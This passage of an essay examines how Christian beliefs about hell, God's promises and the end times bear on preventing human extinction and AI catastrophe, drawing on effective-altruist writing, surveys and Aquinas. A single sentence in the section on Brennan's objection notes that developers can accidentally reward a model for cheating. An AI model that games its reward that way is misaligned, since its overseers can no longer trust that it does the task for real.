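Sampson supports the probability partly with surveys. About 57% of people are Christians or Muslims, and nearly 19% of professional philosophers in a 2020 survey accepted or leaned towards belief in God. He supposes that a third of those philosophers believe in hell, which gives about 6% of a notably sceptical profession. But a commenter pointed out that the 6% need not be sceptical, since the other 94% could account for the profession's reputation. Also, the share of people who believe something is not the probability that it is true.

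Another commenter thought the problem impossible to work on, because converting people to the wrong religion might send more of them to hell. Sampson anticipates something like this objection. He says people should back religions in proportion to their probability, since someone offered two lottery tickets for infinite bliss, one with a 1 in 10,000 chance of winning and the other with a 1 in 3 chance, would not be indifferent between them. This works if a person can rank the religions, but it gives no guidance to a sceptic who finds them equally improbable.

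Sampson treats preventing extinction and saving people from hell as competing uses of the same money, but the two also affect each other. Trillions of people could end up in hell only if humanity survives for a long time, because far fewer have lived so far. Someone who took his argument seriously would need to know p before deciding whether preventing extinction would do good or harm. If missionaries could lower p, evangelism and preventing extinction would each make the other more valuable.

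### More time to repent

If, as in 2 Peter, God is delaying the end to give people time to repent, humans have a reason not to cut that time short. *MSLN Reasons to Oppose X-Risks* similarly argues for preserving civilisation on the grounds that people are less likely to harden themselves against God in an orderly society than in a broken one, so "eternal lives" are at stake. On this view, a global totalitarian state would be a spiritual danger as well as a political one.

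More time could mean longer lives for people who already exist, or it could mean more people. The argument from 2 Peter is mainly about people who already exist. An AI accident that killed eight billion people in a week would cut short the lives of many who might have repented later, which is a loss whatever the value of p. Some who now believe would have lost their faith if they had lived longer, but Christians who think that God wants people to repent will expect the gains to be larger than these losses. The formula applies again to people who do not yet exist, since new generations would include both the saved and the damned.

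The writer's claim about civilisation is doubtful, because the church grew quickly under Roman emperors who persecuted it and has shrunk in some of the richest and best-governed countries. But an argument for giving people time does not depend on prosperity making them religious.

### Whether heaven makes extinction tolerable

Torres thinks that belief in immortal souls made extinction almost unthinkable, and writes in Salon's *We're all gonna die!* (2023) that Christians expect "not termination but transformation". That expectation explains why a believer might find extinction less frightening than an atheist would. Fisher's remark that the bomb could only sweep people into the next world sooner shows the danger of this attitude.

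If going to heaven made up for dying in an extinction, it would also make up for being murdered. Many Christians believe that a baptised baby who dies goes straight to heaven, yet they do not conclude that killing one does no harm. Life on earth must therefore have value apart from what comes after it. In Genesis, God calls what he has made "very good" before anyone has died.

In the creeds, Christians also profess hope in the resurrection of the body, not just the survival of the soul. Aquinas wrote that "my soul is not I", because a human being is body and soul together. On his view, death is a loss even to a saint in heaven until God raises the dead. Jesus wept at the tomb of his friend Lazarus just before bringing him back to life.

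A critic could answer that the resurrection would repair this loss as it would any other death. It would restore the people who had died, but not the generations that had never been born or the work that the living had left unfinished. A review on Thing of Things quotes a passage from *All the Lives You Can Change* that draws on the biblical scholar N. T. Wright, who holds that God's new creation will fulfil people's efforts to build a better world, not replace them. On this view, what people do on earth contributes to the world to come, and a shorter history would contribute less. The reviewer objects that this gives no more reason to prevent wars than to hand out malaria nets, since malaria has no place in the new creation either. That is a fair point about priorities, but both kinds of work depend on humanity surviving.

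Wygnański goes further and thinks belief in eternal life can make people care more about future generations. In his 2024 article, he finds the usual secular motives weak because future people can do nothing for us, it is hard to sympathise with people who may never exist, and loyalty to a group weakens as the group grows. Drawing on the theology of Joseph Ratzinger, later Pope Benedict XVI, he argues that hope in God's kingdom frees people from greed and lets them be generous to those in need. Christians already regard strangers as brothers and sisters in Christ, and he asks why that should exclude people who have not been born. A believer might also care about future people because she expects to meet them in the afterlife.

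## Christian effective altruists and concern for the long-term future

Wygnański also linked faith with concern for later generations in *Why secular hope struggles to promote taking responsibility for the long-term future*, a talk at an academic workshop run by Effective Altruism for Christians. This network tries to interest Christians in effective altruism, a mostly secular movement in which many people think preventing human extinction is among the best things anyone can do. Some of the network's members believe humanity cannot die out, so they have had to ask how much of the movement's thinking about the far future they can share.

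### A small network

Effective Altruism for Christians, a network run by the career advice charity Christians for Impact, estimates that about 80% of people in the effective altruism movement are not religious. The organisers of the 2026 *Christians for Impact Conference* put the number of Christians in the movement at over 500. Members of the network have mostly cared about poverty, which 83 of 156 respondents to one of its community surveys rated extremely important. They disagreed more about evangelism, which 45 rated extremely important and 25 not important.

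In May 2024 the network and Virginia Theological Seminary, near Washington, organised a workshop on Christianity and longtermism. The announcement, *Christianity and Longtermism Workshop*, called it the first academic workshop on the subject and invited papers on topics including population ethics, eschatology and decision theory. The speakers included Eric Sampson, who has argued that longtermists should worry about hell.

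The following month the network updated its list of open questions, EA for Christians' *EACH research agenda* (2024). One was whether the Bible's description of people living at the end times implies that humanity will not die out. Another was whether God and humanity might divide the work, so that people are responsible for relieving poverty but not for avoiding improbable extinctions. The list also included what Christians think about the risks of AI.

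The group was still active in 2026, though more visibly in conferences than in research. Christians for Impact scheduled a weekend conference in Washington for mid-November, expecting about 200 people, and another in London two weeks later. Both included catastrophic risks from AI among their topics. It also planned a San Francisco meeting on AI risk, *For Such a Time as This*, for October or November. The advertised questions were about how dangerous AI is and what Christians can do about it, not whether God would let it end humanity.

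### What 400 Christians said

In May and June 2022 the network surveyed 400 Christians in Britain and the United States. Hautala reports in *Results from a survey of 400 Christians on EA related topics* that he recruited them through Prolific, which pays people to answer questionnaires. All of them were under 65 and took part in both public and private religious activities. He set quotas to match the age and sex of Christians in the two countries, and included questions to catch inattentive respondents.

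Respondents ranked six causes by how much each needed more donations, and said which causes they would never give to. The table shows each cause's average score, from six points for a first place to one for a last place.

| Cause | Ranked first | Average score | Would not donate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poverty and health in developing countries | 49% | 4.8 | 4% |
| Mental health | 23% | 4.3 | Not asked |
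| Global risks unlikely to cause extinction | 13% | 3.9 | 14.9% |
| Human extinction | 8% | 3.0 | 25% |
| Farmed animals | 4% | 2.5 | 24.5% |
| People living in hundreds of years' time | 3% | 2.5 | 27.5% |

Hautala writes in his commentary that 28% would not donate to reduce the risk of extinction, but his table of results gives 25%. He may have taken the 28% from the row about people in later centuries.

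More respondents refused to give money to prevent extinction than to prevent pandemics and nuclear wars that would leave survivors. Some may have refused because they thought God had ruled extinction out, or simply because they thought it unlikely, but the survey did not ask them why. Hautala had no comparison group, so non-Christians might have answered the same way. He also says that he is not a survey expert. About 48% agreed that people have more of an obligation to those alive now than to those who will live in the future, and 27% disagreed. None of the questions mentioned AI.

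### The case in the book

Members of the network wrote *All the Lives You Can Change* to introduce Christians to effective altruism. The non-Christian writer of *Book Review*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, admires them for taking Christianity seriously. Thing of Things, which is more critical, quotes enough of the book to show how they argue for concern about the far future:

1. There may be a great many people in the future.
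2. People tend to give the future too little weight.
3. Long-term work is not futile, because God's new creation will fulfil it.
4. God may preserve humanity through what people do, as he used Mary's obedience and Judas's treachery.

The first two premises come from secular longtermism and the other two from Christian theology. The conclusion is that Christians have reason to invest in institutions and policies that will affect later generations, and that God may call some of them to work on preventing extinction.

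The Christian premises answer objections, but they give no reason to put the far future ahead of present needs. That reason has to come from the number of future people, and Christians have a special reason to doubt that the number will be large, because Christ might return before most of those people are born.

Wohlever Sánchez's *Christianity & Existential Risk*, one of the network's earliest articles on the subject, has the same problem. He borrows an estimate that an existential catastrophe would cost more than 10¹⁶ lives, so that reducing the risk by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth at least 100 million lives. He mentions the second coming but leaves it to theologians. The estimate assumes that about a billion people at a time will live on earth for a billion years. If a Christian thinks there is only a one in a thousand chance of history lasting that long, and ignores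 shorter futures, the same reduction is worth 100,000 lives. That is still a lot for such a small change, but the result depends almost entirely on how long history will last, a question he sets aside.

His own Christian premises are stewardship and free will. He says that the need to reduce existential risk "stands or falls with free will". This claim is too strong, since Calvin thought God determined everything but still expected Hezekiah to keep the city gates shut.

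The network's members disagree about longtermism. According to an article from Effective Altruism for Christians, it seems less prominent among them than in the wider movement. Some reject it because they think biblical ethics is about the present and the near future, others because they trust God not to let humanity die out. They may still value the work that longtermists do. The article adds that effective altruists in general now talk less about the far future and more about catastrophic risks, which makes cooperation easier. Some researchers now warn that AI could kill billions of people within a few years, and a Christian can want to prevent that without having a view on the far future.

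### Brennan's objection

Ozy Brennan, the atheist effective altruist who writes Thing of Things, thinks the book starts from the conclusions of secular longtermists and works backward to Christian reasons for them. According to Brennan, most people who work on AI safety believe that it is extremely hard to make an AI want safe things, that failure might kill everyone, and that this would destroy all value in the universe. A Christian has reason to doubt each of these beliefs, and the case for treating AI risk as overwhelmingly important is weak unless all three are true.

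The doubt about the first belief is the least convincing. Brennan reasons that if morality is a fact about the universe, as most Christians think, the right goals for an AI are different in kind from the many slightly wrong ones, which should make them easier to instil. But knowing what is right doesn't make anyone want to do it. Christians believe that people know God's law and break it, and the Letter of James says that even the demons believe in God. Developers can also still accidentally reward a model for cheating, even if moral facts exist.

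The other two doubts are more serious for Christians who hold the guarantee view. Brennan thinks that if God will not let humanity die out, and if the end of history begins a world of infinite goodness, Christians should worry less about whether there will be a future and more about what it will be like. They might study lock-in, in which one set of values becomes so entrenched that nobody can change it, or gradual disempowerment, in which people slowly hand decisions to machines until they cannot take them back. They might also save money to give away in later centuries, or work to preserve and guide the church. One of Brennan's Christian friends thinks healing the Great Schism, the medieval split between the Catholic and Orthodox churches, may be among the best causes.

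Brennan also objects to the idea that Christians should work to prevent human extinction because God may be using them to do so. Effective altruists judge an action by comparing what happens with what would have happened without it. If humanity was certain to survive, the work made no difference to its survival. Brennan points out that a surgeon in a rich country could use the same excuse and say that God chose her to do her operations, even though someone else would probably have done most of them if she had not become a doctor.

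Brennan is right about this. The idea that God works through people is a good answer to someone who wants to do nothing, but it doesn't help anyone choose between causes, because it applies equally to all of them.

A better reply starts from a possibility Brennan mentions in passing, that God might let civilisation collapse because that was the only way to stop an engineered pandemic from killing everyone. If God keeps humanity alive only through catastrophes like this, preventing the pandemic matters enormously even though humanity would survive either way. Suppose there is a 1% chance of a pandemic that would kill everyone unless God intervened, and that he would save only one person in a hundred. A programme that halved the chance of the pandemic would save just under 40 million lives on average. Someone who didn't believe in the promise would arrive at 40 million, plus all the people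 who would otherwise never be born. The promise therefore removes the unborn from the calculation but hardly changes the value of protecting people alive now.

This reply assumes that God would intervene late. He could instead prevent the virus from being released, in which case the programme would achieve nothing. Brennan wonders whether Christians should therefore concentrate on dangers that would force God to make a bad trade-off, such as pandemics, and leave asteroids to him. But an almighty God could make a virus harmless as easily as divert an asteroid. History is a better guide, since God has allowed plagues and wars to kill huge numbers of people, which gives believers little reason to expect him to stop the next one early.

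Brennan's conclusion would change some priorities. A Christian who was certain that humanity would survive would not pay for shelters meant to keep a few people alive after everyone else had died. She would still have good reason to work on lock-in and gradual disempowerment, since the promise does not rule them out.

The other proposals are less secure. If a guarantee makes it pointless to prevent extinction, it should also be pointless to preserve the church, since Jesus promised that the gates of Hades would not prevail against it. Christians would have to aim at something he did not promise, such as keeping the church alive in a particular country or making it more faithful. Saving money for later centuries is useful only if Christ has not returned by then. If a believer puts the chance of his return at 1% each year, there is only about a 37% chance that anyone will be able to spend the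 money in a hundred years, compared with about 90% if the yearly chance is 0.1%. Waiting also makes little sense if the greatest danger from AI is in the next few years.

### Christians who distrust the alliance

In *What Silicon Valley's New Ethical Thinking Gets Right—and Wrong* (Christianity Today, 2024), the Dutch Reformed theologian Maaike Harmsen admires effective altruists for giving away a tenth of their income. She thinks concern for the future could correct Christians who care about evangelism but neglect God's command to look after the earth. But she finds the movement too utilitarian, too confident that technology can fix problems of the human heart, and too ready to let good ends justify bad means. She cites Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency billionaire who gave longtermism as a reason for founding the company he used to commit fraud.

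She also appeals to the gospels. A shepherd leaves ninety-nine sheep to look for one, a woman pours expensive perfume over Jesus, and the Good Samaritan helps a wounded man without asking whether this is the best use of his time. The perfume is the most difficult case, because Jesus defends the woman against people who say, as effective altruists would, that she should have sold it and given the money to the poor. It shows that Christians need not always do whatever helps the most people. But the shepherd would have been wrong to leave the ninety-nine with a wolf, and none of these stories suggests that Christians may ignore a danger to everyone.

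Harmsen traces effective altruism's secular outlook to Peter Singer, an atheist. That origin is weak evidence about whether its ideas suit Christians, and according to the network's research agenda, the early utilitarians were mostly Christians. Juicy Ecumenism calls effective altruism fundamentally utilitarian, but grants that effective altruists have urged caution about AI and that Christians should know from the Tower of Babel that grasping at technological power is dangerous.

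The former Catholic who debated Wygnański made a deeper criticism. He was impatient with Effective Altruism for Christians because he thought it focused on superficial similarities and treated a vast philosophical difference as a problem of outreach. He thought Christianity could not absorb secular thinking about extinction, partly because that thinking separates facts from values. *Christianity, EA, and the Problem of Vocation* describes a similar contrast in everyday life, saying that some effective altruists admit they cannot fully explain why they put their own families first, whereas Christians can regard raising a family as a calling.

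The title of Roser's *Effective altruism as Egyptian gold for Christians* (2022) refers to the Israelites who left Egypt with their neighbours' gold, which Augustine took as a picture of Christians borrowing what is useful from pagans. Roser lists seven commitments of effective altruism and says that Christianity does not fully embrace all of them, but that they would move most Christians closer to their own ideal.

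People with different moral foundations can agree about malaria nets because they all want to save children's lives. They are less likely to agree about extinction, since many secular longtermists care most about the people who would never be born if humanity went extinct.

### Neighbours who may never exist

Jesus told his followers to love their neighbours as themselves. Breakpoint's *Effective Compassion vs. Effective Altruism* quotes the theologian Oliver O'Donovan's remark that "to love everybody in the world equally is to love nobody very much". In Plough's *Your Shoes Belong to Someone Else*, a Christian who felt ashamed of her own giving after reading Singer still doubts that anyone can love a billion children as they would love a wounded man in front of them. Both are right about affection, but a person can owe something to a stranger without feeling much for him. A motorist, for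 example, must not run over people she has never met.

The same is true of people not yet born, since, as Riedener argued, the duty not to kill does not weaken with time. In Deuteronomy, Moses makes the covenant with those who are "not here with us today" as well as with his hearers, and in John's gospel Jesus prays for people who will believe through his disciples.

All these people will exist at some point, unlike those whom extinction would prevent from being conceived, and Riedener suspects that charity does not require anyone to create people. Love of neighbour therefore gives Christians a strong reason to leave a free and habitable world to any future generations, but no obvious reason to ensure that there are any. It also forbids killing the eight billion people now alive. Christians who think extinction is also wrong because it ends humanity need another reason, such as Riedener's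 argument from the value of human beings.

Christian effective altruists might find a reason to want future people to exist in their belief about creation. Christians teach that God made people out of love, although nobody existed beforehand who could claim to be his neighbour. Couples sometimes want a child for a similar reason. This suggests that love can be a reason to bring people into existence as well as to look after those already here. Bringing them into existence would be generous, but not something owed to anyone.

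## Whether end-times belief weakens support for preventing catastrophe

Torres predicted in 2017 that religious people would worry less than others about disasters that could kill everyone. Many theologians would answer that trust in God's promises is no reason to neglect such disasters, but most believers have not read those theologians. Researchers have looked for this effect in surveys about climate change and other global dangers, but hardly at all in surveys about AI.

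### Torres's prediction

Torres thought believers might ignore a danger because they think God controls it or, at the extreme, welcome it with what the philosopher Jerry Walls calls "a certain grim satisfaction". People who think extinction is impossible would also see no point in trying to prevent it. Torres expected the problem to grow, because the Pew Research Center projected that 87% of the world's people would belong to a religion by 2050.

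Most of the evidence is about climate change. In a 2016 American survey that Torres cites, 11% of people overall and 26% of evangelicals agreed that they didn't need to worry about global warming because the end times were coming. Torres also cites a 2014 British study in which Christians and Muslims felt little urgency about the climate, partly because they believed in an afterlife and in God's intervention.

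So some believers do reason as Torres feared, although about three-quarters of American evangelicals did not endorse the idea even when a pollster offered it to them. Such answers are also weak evidence about causes. Someone who dislikes fuel taxes for other reasons may agree with a religious argument against them because it supports his view.

Torres used Bruce Tonn's 2009 survey, reported in *Beliefs about Human Extinction*, to show that Christians do not expect extinction. In the online questionnaire, which asked about extinction directly, 45% of almost 600 respondents thought humans would become extinct. Many of them thought it could happen within 500 to 1,000 years, and others put it at least 5,000 years away. Secular people were more likely than Protestants to expect extinction, which fits Torres's account of what believers think.

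Secular people do not necessarily do more to prevent extinction. Tonn also found that people were more likely to expect extinction if they thought humans had little control over their future. An unbeliever who thinks humanity is doomed has as little reason to act as a believer who thinks it is safe. There is some evidence of such fatalism outside Christianity. A political scientist writing on the University of Michigan's CPS Blog measured how apocalyptic Americans' views of the future were, and found that Christians tended to score lower than non-Christians and people without a religion. Those with the highest scores were about 10% less motivated to vote in the 2024 election.

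### What people mean by the end times

How many Americans say they believe in the end times depends heavily on the question asked. *The Political Implications of End Times Belief*, a 2020 post on the religion and politics blog Religion in Public, compares several surveys and finds that more people agree when the end sounds distant. The table adds more recent results.

| Belief | Survey | Share of Americans |
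|---|---|---|
| The world will end in my lifetime, as Revelation predicts | PRRI, 2012 | 13% |
| Jesus will definitely or probably return in my lifetime | Pew, 2022 | 10% |
| Jesus will definitely or probably return by 2050 | Pew, 2010 | 41% |
| We are living in the end times | Pew, 2022 | 39% |
| Jesus will return someday | Pew, 2022 | 55% |

In a 2022 Pew Research Center survey of 10,156 American adults, at least 29% thought they were living in the end times but did not think it likely that Jesus would return in their lifetime. These views can be compatible, because many Christians believe that the last days began in the first century. In Acts 2, Peter tells a crowd in Jerusalem that a prophecy about the last days is already coming true. Someone who believes this may expect history to go on for centuries.

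Pew asked about the end times partly to see whether such beliefs affected views on the environment. Of the people who thought they were living in the end times, 51% called climate change a very or extremely serious problem, compared with 62% of those who did not. The difference is modest, and the comparison does not adjust for politics or education. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to believe in the end times, and people without a degree were more likely than graduates.

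End-times belief does not always go with conservative politics, however. In Pew's survey, 76% of Protestants in historically Black churches thought they were living in the end times, compared with 63% of evangelicals. Most Black Protestants vote for Democrats, and polls usually find them more worried about climate change than white evangelicals are. If end-times belief by itself made people indifferent, Black Protestants should be among the least concerned.

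Fear can also produce the belief. Religion in Public found that in the spring of 2020, when states were locking down because of the coronavirus, more than a third of Americans agreed they were living in the end times. It took this as a measure of how frightened people were. Alarming news about AI could have the same effect. A survey might then find that people who expect the end are more worried about AI, even though the worry came first.

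### Climate policy and the Second Coming

In *End-Times Theology, the Shadow of the Future, and Public Resistance*, the political scientists Barker and Bearce (2013) studied why Americans gave only tepid support to government action on global warming. They thought people who expect the world to end would resist paying now for benefits in the distant future. In an American survey from the mid-2000s, people who believed that Jesus would return to earth someday were more than 12 percentage points less likely than people who did not to agree strongly that the government should act at once.

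That figure adjusts for other differences between the two groups, including party, ideology and distrust of the media. Without adjusting for those three, the gap was nearer 20 points. The larger figure may be better if belief in the Second Coming helps make people Republicans, because adjusting for party then removes part of the effect that Barker and Bearce were looking for. But if people adopt their views on both religion and climate from their community, even the smaller figure may be too large.

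Barker and Bearce's explanation is doubtful. They assumed that unbelievers have little reason to doubt that humankind will last for ever, while believers think it will end. In *Is Belief in the Second Coming of Christ Bad for Creation?*, an angry reply on Religion & Liberty Online, the evangelical writer Joe Carter says that this is backwards, because most secular people expect humanity to disappear eventually while Christians expect to live for ever in their bodies on the earth. Tonn's survey supports Carter's claim about secular people.

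Carter also rightly objects that the Nicene Creed includes the return of Jesus, so the survey question picks out almost every orthodox Christian, not only those preoccupied with the end times. The 56% of respondents who said yes must have included both people who watch the news for signs of the Antichrist and people who recite the creed on Sundays and think no more about it. The 12 points may therefore reflect any of the many differences between practising Christians and everyone else. But if only the keenest believers neglect the future, a question this broad would hide how much they neglect it.

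Religion Dispatches' *Does End Time Belief Really Cause Climate Change Apathy?* has the most detailed criticism of Barker and Bearce's survey, from a researcher who spent 14 months interviewing conservative Christians. The survey asked people whether they agreed that global warming "is a problem that requires immediate government action" to prevent devastation and catastrophic loss of life. A person might reject that statement because she doubts the warming, distrusts the government or does not think action is urgent. Many interviewees deeply distrusted the government because they thought it had taken prayer out of schools. In all nine focus groups, people also believed that scientists were predicting the end of the world, and they rejected that prediction because the Bible says how the world will end. The word "catastrophic" may have reminded respondents of this disagreement.

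The researcher found some of the apathy Torres described. In a small Pentecostal church where the pastor had just preached on the signs of the end, one woman said that she didn't want polar bears to die, but that their loss was part of the world ending as it was supposed to, so money spent on research was wasted. Elsewhere, people who believed in Christ's return but did not think it was close mostly said that they had a duty to look after the earth, and pointed out that they kept bank accounts and sent their children to college. Few of them did much for the environment beyond recycling, but the same could be said of many people who never think about the Second Coming.

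Robin Globus Veldman, a scholar of religion, makes a similar distinction in an interview with Lohr, in *The Gospel of Climate Change Skepticism*. "Hot" millennialists are excited about the end and watch for signs of it, while "cool" millennialists think nobody can predict it. Cool millennialists were far more common among the evangelicals she met. Her interviews with them seem to be the same ones Religion Dispatches describes, so the two accounts should not count as separate evidence.

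Veldman thinks politics explains evangelical scepticism about climate change better than eschatology does. Evangelicals had come to see themselves as an embattled minority in a secular country, and their leaders had allied with opponents of business regulation. When a group of evangelicals called for climate laws in 2006, those leaders campaigned against them, and scepticism became the normal evangelical view only after that. Evangelical beliefs about Christ's return had not changed, so they cannot explain the shift by themselves.

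### Five kinds of belief about the end

Psychologists have since produced much better evidence. Billet, White, Shariff and colleagues (2026), in *End of world beliefs are common, diverse, and predict how people perceive*, treated belief in the end of the world as several beliefs that might have different effects. They first developed a 25-item questionnaire through six pilot studies of 2,079 people in all, including students and members of the public in Canada and the United States.

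In mid-2025 they gave it to 1,409 American adults, including Catholics, mainline Protestants, evangelical Protestants, Jews, Muslims and people with no religion. They preregistered the study by publishing their hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting any data. This stops researchers from finding a pattern in the results and then claiming to have expected it.

Each participant considered one randomly assigned kind of global risk: economic, environmental, geopolitical, societal or technological. Participants rated how severe the risk was and how much of it they would tolerate, and said whether they would support extreme action against it. The three actions were spending 10% of the country's GDP on the problem, imposing martial law, and "completely overthrowing the current government and social order" (quoted in Felton, 2026, *Nearly A Third Of Americans Believe That The World Will End*).

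The table gives the questionnaire's five dimensions and the pattern that Billet and his colleagues found for each.

| Dimension | What it measures | People with high scores tended to |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness | How soon the end will come | See the risk as more severe and support extreme action more |
| Human cause | Whether people will bring it about | See the risk as more severe and support extreme action more |
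| Divine cause | Whether God or another supernatural power will bring it about | Support extreme action less |
| Personal control | How much influence the person has over it | Tolerate more risk and support extreme action more |
| Emotional valence | Whether the end will be good or bad, with high scores for good | Tolerate more risk and support extreme action more |

The result for divine cause is the best support for Torres in any of these surveys. People who think God controls the end are less willing to back drastic measures against the dangers that might bring it. But the result for closeness contradicts Barker and Bearce's theory. In UC Irvine's *Apocalypse now?*, Billet says that people who expect the end soon do care about the future, since they supported action more than others did.

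These effects oppose each other in the same person. In *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans* (Petrova, 2026), evangelicals and Muslims scored high on belief in a divine cause and were more likely to see the end as good. Evangelicals also thought it was closer than other Christians did. Their belief in a divine cause should lower their support for action, while their sense that the end is near and good should raise it. Belief in the end times is therefore not enough to predict whether someone will support prevention. People can also believe that both God and humans will cause the end, and most participants in every group thought that humans would play a part.

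StudyFinds' *Doomsday Believers No Longer Fringe* (2026) reports that beliefs about the end accounted for about 15% of the variation in how severe people thought the risks were, and about 16% of the variation in how much risk they would tolerate. Those figures are respectable for a survey of attitudes, and few other factors in the analysis explained more. But the beliefs are a weak guide to individuals. Using them to guess each person's severity rating would typically give an error only about 8% smaller than guessing the average every time. The percentages also cover all five dimensions of belief together, so they do not show how much difference belief in a divine cause made.

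### Why would people who welcome the end try to prevent it?

People who thought the end of the world would turn out well were more willing to support extreme action to prevent global disasters. The researchers could not explain this. They suspected that it might reflect ideological extremism, but the result held when they controlled for religious fundamentalism and conspiratorial thinking.

Billet says in DW's *American apocalypse* (2026) that people can bear threats that distress others if they believe that their actions matter and that a utopia will follow the end. That would explain their tolerance of risk, but not their wish to act.

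The choice of extreme actions may explain the result. Someone who looks forward to a new and better order might like the idea of overthrowing the present one, whether or not that prevented a pandemic, and their answer would then show support for upheaval rather than prevention. Separate results for the three actions would help to test this, since a person who only wanted to prevent disaster should prefer the spending to the revolution. Some people also tend to agree with whatever a questionnaire says, which could raise their scores on both the beliefs and the actions.

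In Nautilus' *What Doomsday Prophecies Say About Us*, the historian Matthew Gabriele also finds the result counterintuitive, but offers a historical reason why believers might act. Medieval Catholic and Orthodox Christians often thought people could delay the end by supporting a godly king or reforming society. He suspects that Calvinists, who believe in predestination, would see less point in trying. This is plausible, although Calvin condemned idleness. Billet's team did not separate Calvinists from other Protestants, but a survey that did could test Gabriele's guess fairly easily.

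### What the results can show about AI

People were randomly assigned a risk to think about, but their religion could not be assigned, so the links between belief and support for action are correlations. People who attribute the end to God may differ from others in ways the researchers did not measure, such as how much they trust the experts who warn of disaster.

Political orientation, the obvious alternative explanation, seems less of a problem here than in the climate surveys. Felton quotes the paper's finding that it explained less than 6% of the variation in people's beliefs about the end, which means a correlation below 0.25. Even if political orientation had a correlation of 0.5 with support for action, it could create a false correlation of only about 0.12 between the belief and the support. The researchers also controlled for conservatism.

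The technological category included AI, but the published results combine all five risks, so they don't show what the technology group alone thought. That group would have had about 280 people, too few for researchers to distinguish a correlation below roughly 0.12 from chance. If the group were divided again by religion, each part would have fewer than 50 people, and the threshold would rise to almost 0.3. The category also covered disinformation, so some people may have been rating the danger of false news stories rather than the chance that a machine might kill everyone.

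The study's measure of support is a poor guide to people's views on AI policy. Ten per cent of American GDP is about three trillion dollars a year, and a sensible person could refuse to spend that much, or to live under martial law, and still want the government to test AI systems before companies release them. Lower support for extreme action among people who see God as the cause may partly reflect moderation. These people could also support ordinary safety rules less, but the study does not show this.

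The researchers also did not ask whether God would let humanity die out. Billet told DW that some people take "the end of the world" to mean human extinction, while others take it to mean the collapse of civilisation or its transformation into something better. Believers who expect God to end history may disagree about whether people could destroy themselves first. Defenders of the guarantee view disagree with people such as Wygnański on this point, and the survey could not distinguish between the two positions.

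End-times belief may affect support for preventing an AI catastrophe differently from support for addressing climate change. Barker and Bearce's explanation depends on the benefits of action being far in the future. Some AI researchers expect a catastrophe within about three years, so even a Christian who thinks Jesus will return in fifty years has no reason to dismiss it as too distant. But the belief that God controls the end would have the same effect for both dangers. AI was also less partisan in 2026 than climate policy was in the years Veldman studied, and evangelical leaders had publicly opposed building machines that nobody can control. That may change if Trump's dismissal of the danger persuades his supporters.

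Other countries may differ too. UBC Psychology's *Apocalyptic beliefs are no longer fringe* reports that researchers tested the link between these beliefs and responses to risk only in the United States, although Canadians thought about the end in similar ways. Muslims had the highest average scores on all five dimensions, but American Muslims are a small minority in a mostly Christian country, so their answers are weak evidence about Egypt or Indonesia.

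### A decisive study of AI

A better study would ask participants how sure they were that God has promised humanity will survive until the end, and separately whether they thought he would keep such a promise without human help. Many Christians hold the first belief and reject the second, and only the two together give a clear reason for doing nothing. Researchers would also need to ask how likely participants thought an AI catastrophe was, to distinguish religious confidence from ordinary scepticism about the technology.

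The study should measure support for things that a government or a citizen might really do, such as requiring safety tests, licensing powerful systems or banning superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe. Participants could also divide a small sum of real money between an AI safety charity and another cause, since people can agree with a policy without giving anything up. Some participants would consider a disaster that killed everyone, some a disaster that left one person in a hundred alive, and others permanent rule by machines. If belief in God's promise reduced support only in the case of extinction, the effect would roughly match what the doctrine implies. If it reduced support in all three cases, Torres's fear would be justified, because the promise does not cover the other two.

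Showing cause and effect requires an experiment. Researchers could randomly assign Christians to read a short sermon on God's promise that humanity will survive, the same sermon with the story of Paul's shipwreck added to show that God works through people, or a sermon on another subject. They would then compare support for AI safety measures across the groups. This would show whether the message pastors choose affects that support, though it would not change anyone's deepest beliefs. To detect a difference of five percentage points reliably, they would need about 1,600 people in each group, or 4,800 altogether, which is more than three times as many as Billet's team had in their main study.

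Researchers should also question the same people again after a year or two. If believers who in 2026 trusted God to preserve humanity became less worried than others as the warnings about AI continued, that would suggest that the belief came first. If people began to expect the end only after becoming frightened of AI, the fear would have influenced the belief.

The Oregon Research Institute began a suitable project in May 2025. *The End of the World* describes plans for representative American surveys and experiments on how the public sees human extinction and the disasters that might cause it, including tests of different ways to communicate the risks. The institute calls it the first systematic study of these views. Its researchers intend to examine cultural influences on them, so they could easily add a question about God's promises.

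## Hope and optimism

A pastor who doubts that God has promised humanity's survival, or who fears that such a promise makes people complacent, can still preach hope, which many theologians distinguish from optimism. An optimist forecasts that things will go well, and events can prove her wrong. Theological hope is trust in God for a good that is hard to attain, and people can have it while expecting a disaster first. Elizabeth Anderson concedes in *The Ordeal of Hope* that the virtue of hope often looks like "naïve optimism" amid war, climate change and declining churches.

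### Aquinas on hope

Aquinas treats hope as both a feeling and a virtue. In *Of The Irascible Passions, And First, Of Hope And Despair*, he says that people hope for something good, in the future, hard to obtain and yet possible. By this definition, people who are certain that AI will turn out well, or certain that it will kill everyone, do not hope for a good outcome. Aquinas also noticed that youth and drink make people hopeful, in a way that is close to optimism. Catholic Treasury Network, summarising the passage, explains that a drunk man expects to do things he would not attempt when sober.

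The virtue of hope differs from optimism because it relies on God. In *Of Hope, Considered In Itself* (*Summa Theologiae* II-II, q.17), Aquinas argues that people should hope from God for "nothing less than Himself", so the main object of hope is eternal life. They may also hope for earthly goods in relation to that end, and put their hope in other people as instruments through whom God helps. A Christian can therefore hope that God will bring humanity safely through the development of AI, through the work of engineers and diplomats.

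This hope could seem selfish, because Aquinas says that it directly concerns a person's own good. In *Going Further Together*, Grasso (2026) starts from that difficulty and asks how Christian communities can share hope. Aquinas answers that love unites people, so someone can hope for another's eternal life as for her own.

Aquinas also holds that faith comes before hope, because people must first believe that God's help is available. Christians believe that God offers them help towards eternal life, but those who hold the possibility view do not believe that God has promised to keep the species alive. Their hope for humanity's survival is therefore like a prayer for a sick child, which God may or may not grant.

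### Despair and presumption

Aquinas, in *Summa Theologica* (II-II, q.20-21), describes two sins against hope, despair and presumption. People who despair give up on God's mercy, sometimes while believing that God forgives others. Aquinas thought hatred of God a worse sin, but despair a more dangerous one, because people without hope stop resisting evil. He traced despair partly to sloth, a dejection that makes a difficult good seem impossible. People who presume expect God's forgiveness without repenting, or heaven without doing good. They can also rely too much on their own strength and attempt what is beyond them.

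The sins of despair and presumption each resemble a common reaction to AI. People who say that objecting is pointless because the companies will build superintelligence anyway sound despairing. People who say that nothing need be done sound presumptuous, whether they rely on God to step in or on engineers to solve the problem in time.

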